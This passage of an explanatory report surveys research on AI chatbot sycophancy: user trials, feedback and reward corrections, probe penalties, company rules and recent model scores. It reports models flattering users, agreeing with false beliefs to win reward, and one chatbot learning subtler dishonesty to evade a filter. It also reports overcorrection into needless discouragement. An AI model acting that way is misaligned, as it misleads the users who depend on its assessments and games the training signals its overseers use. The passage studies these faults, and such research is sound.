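In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants' average rating of how likely they were to use a chatbot again was 13% higher for the agreeable one. Cheng and colleagues describe this as participants being 13% more likely to return, but someone who moves from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale may have a dozen alternatives and may never open the chatbot again.

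The three-week trial recorded whether people returned, but it paid them to return. About 84% of those with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot therefore drove few people away, but the cash bonus could easily have hidden differences in how much people wanted to use each one.

Companies can observe whether users come back without being paid to, and their results are mixed. People in OpenAI's A/B tests came back more often to the flattering version of GPT-4o, while users of the mental-health app Ash came back more often when its instructions favoured honesty over agreement. Neither company isolated the effect of sycophancy.

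A more informative trial would give people free access to one of two equally warm chatbots, one that corrected their mistakes and one that didn't. After six months, the researchers would record who was still using each chatbot and ask participants how the advice had turned out. If people kept using the agreeable chatbot even after its advice had turned out badly, that would be much stronger evidence that they want sycophancy than a high rating at the end of a conversation.

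## Which countermeasures work, and how current models score

A developer who wants a less sycophantic chatbot can collect different feedback, change how the reward uses that feedback, or test each new version before release. Small experiments suggest that better feedback and a corrected reward can both help. Companies publish too little about their release tests for outsiders to judge how well the tests work.

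### Ratings from someone other than the user

Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture implies that sycophancy would fall if strangers rated the replies instead of the people who wrote the prompts.

A hypothetical example shows how much could depend on who rates the answers. Suppose raters who hold a misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters do so 30% of the time. Before training, the model agrees with the misconception in 30% of its answers. Idealised training then applies an optimisation pressure of β = 1.

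| Who rates the replies | Agreeing answer wins | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| The people who wrote the prompts | 80% | 63% |
| Strangers, a fifth of whom share the misconception | 40% | 22% |
| Strangers, four fifths of whom share it | 70% | 50% |

Strangers help a lot with unusual mistakes but much less with common ones. They can still fall for a persuasive falsehood, as the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study did, or prefer the answer that seems kinder.

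Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or with oversight by other models. That would remove individual raters' misconceptions, but not a bias that the judging model had learned from people.

### Ratings after the outcome is known

A shopper who asks a chatbot whether a television has an 8K screen will probably be pleased to hear "yes", but much less pleased when the television arrives without one. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to collect the later opinion. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, then rates the chatbot only after a language model has simulated the outcome.

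A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by raising the customer's hopes. In the new method, the outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating. Errors in the simulation don't restore the incentive to exaggerate, as long as the chatbot can't influence them.

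Liang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the outcome. They then had 200 people each shop with one of the two models. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a product with the feature, the score was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid, so paying twice the lowest price scored 0.5.

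| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. But until they found out what they had bought, they liked their chatbot as much as the other group liked theirs. An A/B test that used ratings from the end of the conversation would have found no meaningful difference between the two chatbots.

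This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the setting suits the method. A television either has an 8K screen or it doesn't, participants chose from a short menu of questions, and the chatbot's answers were written in advance. A simulation of how a marriage will go after a frank conversation would be far less reliable.

The improvement also carried over only weakly to sycophancy. On the sycophancy part of TrustLLM, a general benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on later ratings. The chatbot had learned to stop inventing product features, which is a different skill from contradicting a user's opinion.

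### Optimising for long-term well-being

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate for long-term benefit. Users would opt in and choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them when it matters. The chatbot would briefly explain any pushback, and the user could overrule it.

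One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeated over several weeks it may keep the user from facing the truth. Rating each reply separately would not penalise this pattern.

The paper proposes three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's view. The second uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third requires following up with people and training on whole conversations, preferring those that led to less regret.

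Only the follow-up measures the outcome directly. The signals that are easier to collect are proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them as it does to thumbs-up ratings. For example, a chatbot trained to invite perspective-taking could learn to add "how might she see it?" to every reply.

Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. They reply to the objection that most people are happy with ordinary preference training by saying that the default can stay, because they are asking for an additional mode. They accept that long-term measurement is noisy and could invade privacy, so they want it to be voluntary and minimal. They also accept that any idea of well-being involves contested values. Letting users choose the mode and switch back reduces the paternalism, though a company can still steer people by how it labels the options.

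The last objection is that companies could change the product around the model instead of its training, for instance by adding reminders or a menu of roles. Anderson and colleagues reply that such features would constantly have to counteract the model's learned tendency to please.

Measurement seems the hardest problem. Someone may have twenty conversations about a relationship over three months and then regret how it ended, with no way to tell which reply contributed. The people who answer a follow-up survey may also be those whose problems turned out well. The paper doesn't address a further weakness of an opt-in mode, that people who most enjoy flattery have the least reason to switch the flattery off.

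The proposal is an argument rather than an experiment, so it can't show that such a mode would improve anyone's life.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If a developer can't fix the feedback, it can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues ask what is the smallest change that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. Their answer is to subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

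$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored 1.0 and corrections 0.5, so their weights at β = 4 were 54.6 and 7.4. This gives a penalty of 0.5. Both kinds of answer then score 0.5, so training no longer favours either.

| Penalty | Answers that agree after training |
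|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 30% (the starting rate) |
| 1.0 | 5% |

Of all the methods that keep agreement at or below its starting rate, this one produces the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. It leaves the relative probabilities of different corrections unchanged, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about writing good corrections.

The right penalty can change with the optimisation pressure, β. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, most corrections score 0 and the best 10% of corrections score 3. The right penalty is then 0.40 at β = 0.5 but zero at β = 2, because at the higher pressure the best corrections outweigh the agreeing answers without a penalty.

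Calculating a penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. The paper therefore also describes a single penalty that keeps average agreement steady across all prompts with false beliefs, though agreement still rises on some of them. For example, agreement might start at 30% on every prompt, with a reward gap of 0.5 on half the prompts and no gap on the other half. At β = 4, a penalty of about 0.30 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first half and falls to 11% on the second.

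Returning to the starting rate is also a modest goal if the starting model is already sycophantic. Yao and colleagues found that even pretrained models defer to claims in the prompt, while the tendency to drop an answer when a user objects mostly appears later. If the starting model is the pretrained one, a correction could therefore prevent much of the second tendency but leave the first in place. If the starting model had already been fine-tuned, the correction could leave both.

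### Detecting agreement

The penalty works only if something can detect agreement with a false belief during training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity. They trained the probe on labelled examples to score each answer for sycophancy, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They set the multiple so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward.

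The researchers tested this on 300 poems. A chatbot commented on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they liked it, and once after they said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. When the researchers used the ordinary reward to pick the best of up to 32 comments, the user's opinion affected the comments more as the number of candidates grew, but with the penalty, it affected them less.

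Shapira and colleagues cite this as empirical support for a single penalty. The support is partial, because an opinion about a poem isn't a false belief, and Papadatos and Freedman penalised sycophantic answers whether or not the user was mistaken. They also didn't measure whether the comments remained useful. They used best-of-N rather than reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to find answers that the probe misjudges.

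Fein and colleagues looked for the cost that this experiment left out. They estimated the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, then removed it. If $h$ is the activity and $p$ is a direction of length one, the corrected activity is

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The same method worked well on simpler faults. For example, it reduced the reward models' bias against answers that express uncertainty, with almost no loss of general accuracy. It failed on sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. The reward models seem to represent agreement with the user and answer quality in overlapping ways.

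A detector that misses subtle agreement can change the form of sycophancy more than its frequency. In the earlier example, 30% of answers agree with the user's belief. If the detector catches only two thirds of these, missing those that endorse the belief through selective emphasis, agreement still rises to 57% with a penalty of 0.5 at β = 4, and the detector misses about four fifths of it. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their booking chatbot learned a less obvious form of dishonesty because of a filter.

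The detector must also establish that the belief is false. If it classifies a true belief as false, the penalty discourages an answer that training should encourage. A developer can avoid this by checking the facts when a question has a known answer. For advice about a quarrel, deciding whether the belief is false requires the same judgement that made the question difficult.

Other methods have had uneven results too. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier attempt to fine-tune models on artificial examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. This reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on questions of the same type, but didn't help with questions about politics or philosophy. Another group adjusted a model's internal activity as it wrote. Subtracting a "sycophancy" direction reduced sycophancy as intended, but adding the direction also reduced it.

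### Written rules and release checks

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly instruct their models not to flatter people. From early 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec said that models should help users rather than always agree with them, and that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. In October 2026 the company retired much of the document's detailed guidance on style and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

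The document makes faithfulness to the user's intent its foundation and treats the user's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they value. This leaves the model to decide what to do when a user clearly wants reassurance but the honest answer isn't reassuring.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to be sycophantic and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming.

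Rules like these give outsiders a standard for judging a model's behaviour. They affect that behaviour only as far as training and testing enforce them, and a company can publish a rule against flattery while still training its model with a reward that favours flattery.

Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's promise to let behavioural problems block a release, because companies rarely announce the versions they reject. Slingshot AI's rejection of a sycophantic prompt for its mental-health chatbot is a clearer case of a company rejecting a version.

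Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report released with the model, includes sycophancy in its alignment assessment. It separately lists the evaluations that company policy requires. The card is therefore evidence that Anthropic measures sycophancy, but not that a bad result would delay a model's release.

### How recent models score

Companies mostly report progress. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. PulseAugur's automated news summary, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 shows reduced sycophancy but faces subagent refusals*, reports that the company also found less sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance.

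*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit that compared two versions of ChatGPT through the ordinary chat interface, also found an improvement. The GPT-5 version was less sycophantic than the GPT-4o version and less likely to escalate a conversation or reinforce delusions, but it still did these things to a substantial degree.

Other recent tests are less encouraging. A Russian news report, *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), describes a Stanford study of 50 well-known quirks of language models, taken from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. The researchers repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after the first paper to describe them. Three had grown stronger, including the tendency to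 agree with the user.

A November 2026 study by UNESCO and University College London found that users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established facts about the climate, according to BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026). Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that chatbots reject an absurd claim at first but may repeat it after several rounds of pushback. According to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the University of Cincinnati says companies have made substantial changes since that study.

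These results conflict less than they seem to. A new model can be less sycophantic than the one it replaced and still give way under sustained pressure. Anthropic compared successive models from one company, whereas the Stanford study looked for a trend across many models and used prompts written for older models.

Scores are safest to compare when they come from a single test run on several models under the same conditions. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 models this way. The delusion audit's results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o can also be compared with each other. Scores from one study can't be compared with scores from the other because the two studies count different behaviours. Few scores have been published for models released in the autumn of 2026.

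Even a fair comparison can go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same API endpoint, the connection through which software uses a model, twice in two months and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Scores therefore need to be reported with the test date as well as the model's name.

An average score can also hide how sycophancy changes during a conversation. Suppose judges rate the sycophancy of four successive replies as 5, 5, 5 and 5 in one conversation and 2, 4, 6 and 8 in another. Both conversations average 5, but sycophancy rises only in the second. The audit found real conversations with nearly identical averages that developed in very different ways.

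Most tests start with an empty conversation and no information about the user, which may make models look better than they are in daily use. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which earlier conversation made four of five models more agreeable. A short profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. The models also mirrored users' political beliefs more, but only when they could accurately infer those beliefs from the conversation.

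### When a model disagrees too much

If a test includes only mistaken users, a model that always contradicts the user gets the best score. Fein and colleagues avoided this by having the user suggest the right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others.

The last two columns of the table give estimates of how often each reward model would favour the right answer if 50% or 95% of users were right, counting only questions the model gets right unaided. These estimates are based on the assumption that a model which rejects a wrong suggestion then picks the right answer.

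| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right | Right if 50% of users are right | Right if 95% of users are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 86% | 95% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 79% | 88% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 70% | 83% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% | 71% | 97% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% | 48% | 59% |

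AllenAI's model has the worst sycophancy score of the newer four, but it is the most accurate of all when more than about 90% of users are right. Which model is better therefore depends on how often users are wrong and how much harm comes from confirming their mistakes. In medicine, confirming a wrong dose is worse than questioning a correct one, so a developer might reasonably accept some needless objections.

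Chatbots can show the same trade-off. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's test, half of the suggestions were right. The published acceptance rates were 21% for Claude Opus 5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. If those rates cover the whole test, Opus 5 accepted at most 42% of the right suggestions, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 56% of the wrong ones.

Developers have overcorrected for other biases. Older reward models favoured long answers, so developers selected the training data for newer ones to remove this bias. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models now penalise length, and sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

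Anthropic noted possible overcorrection in Sonnet 5. Sycophancy had generally improved, except for what the company called "wet blanket" responses, a phrase that suggests needless discouragement. Answering a sound business plan with a list of everything that could go wrong, like sycophancy, gives the user an inaccurate assessment.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, which is a separate problem, because a chatbot can be right about everything and still be unpleasant to talk to. Anderson and colleagues blame the single default role, which makes a chatbot either go along with a request or bluntly refuse it. A menu of roles would let people ask for criticism when they want it. It would also let a developer make the concierge as friendly as users like, as long as it corrected a wrong budget total as reliably as the coach did.
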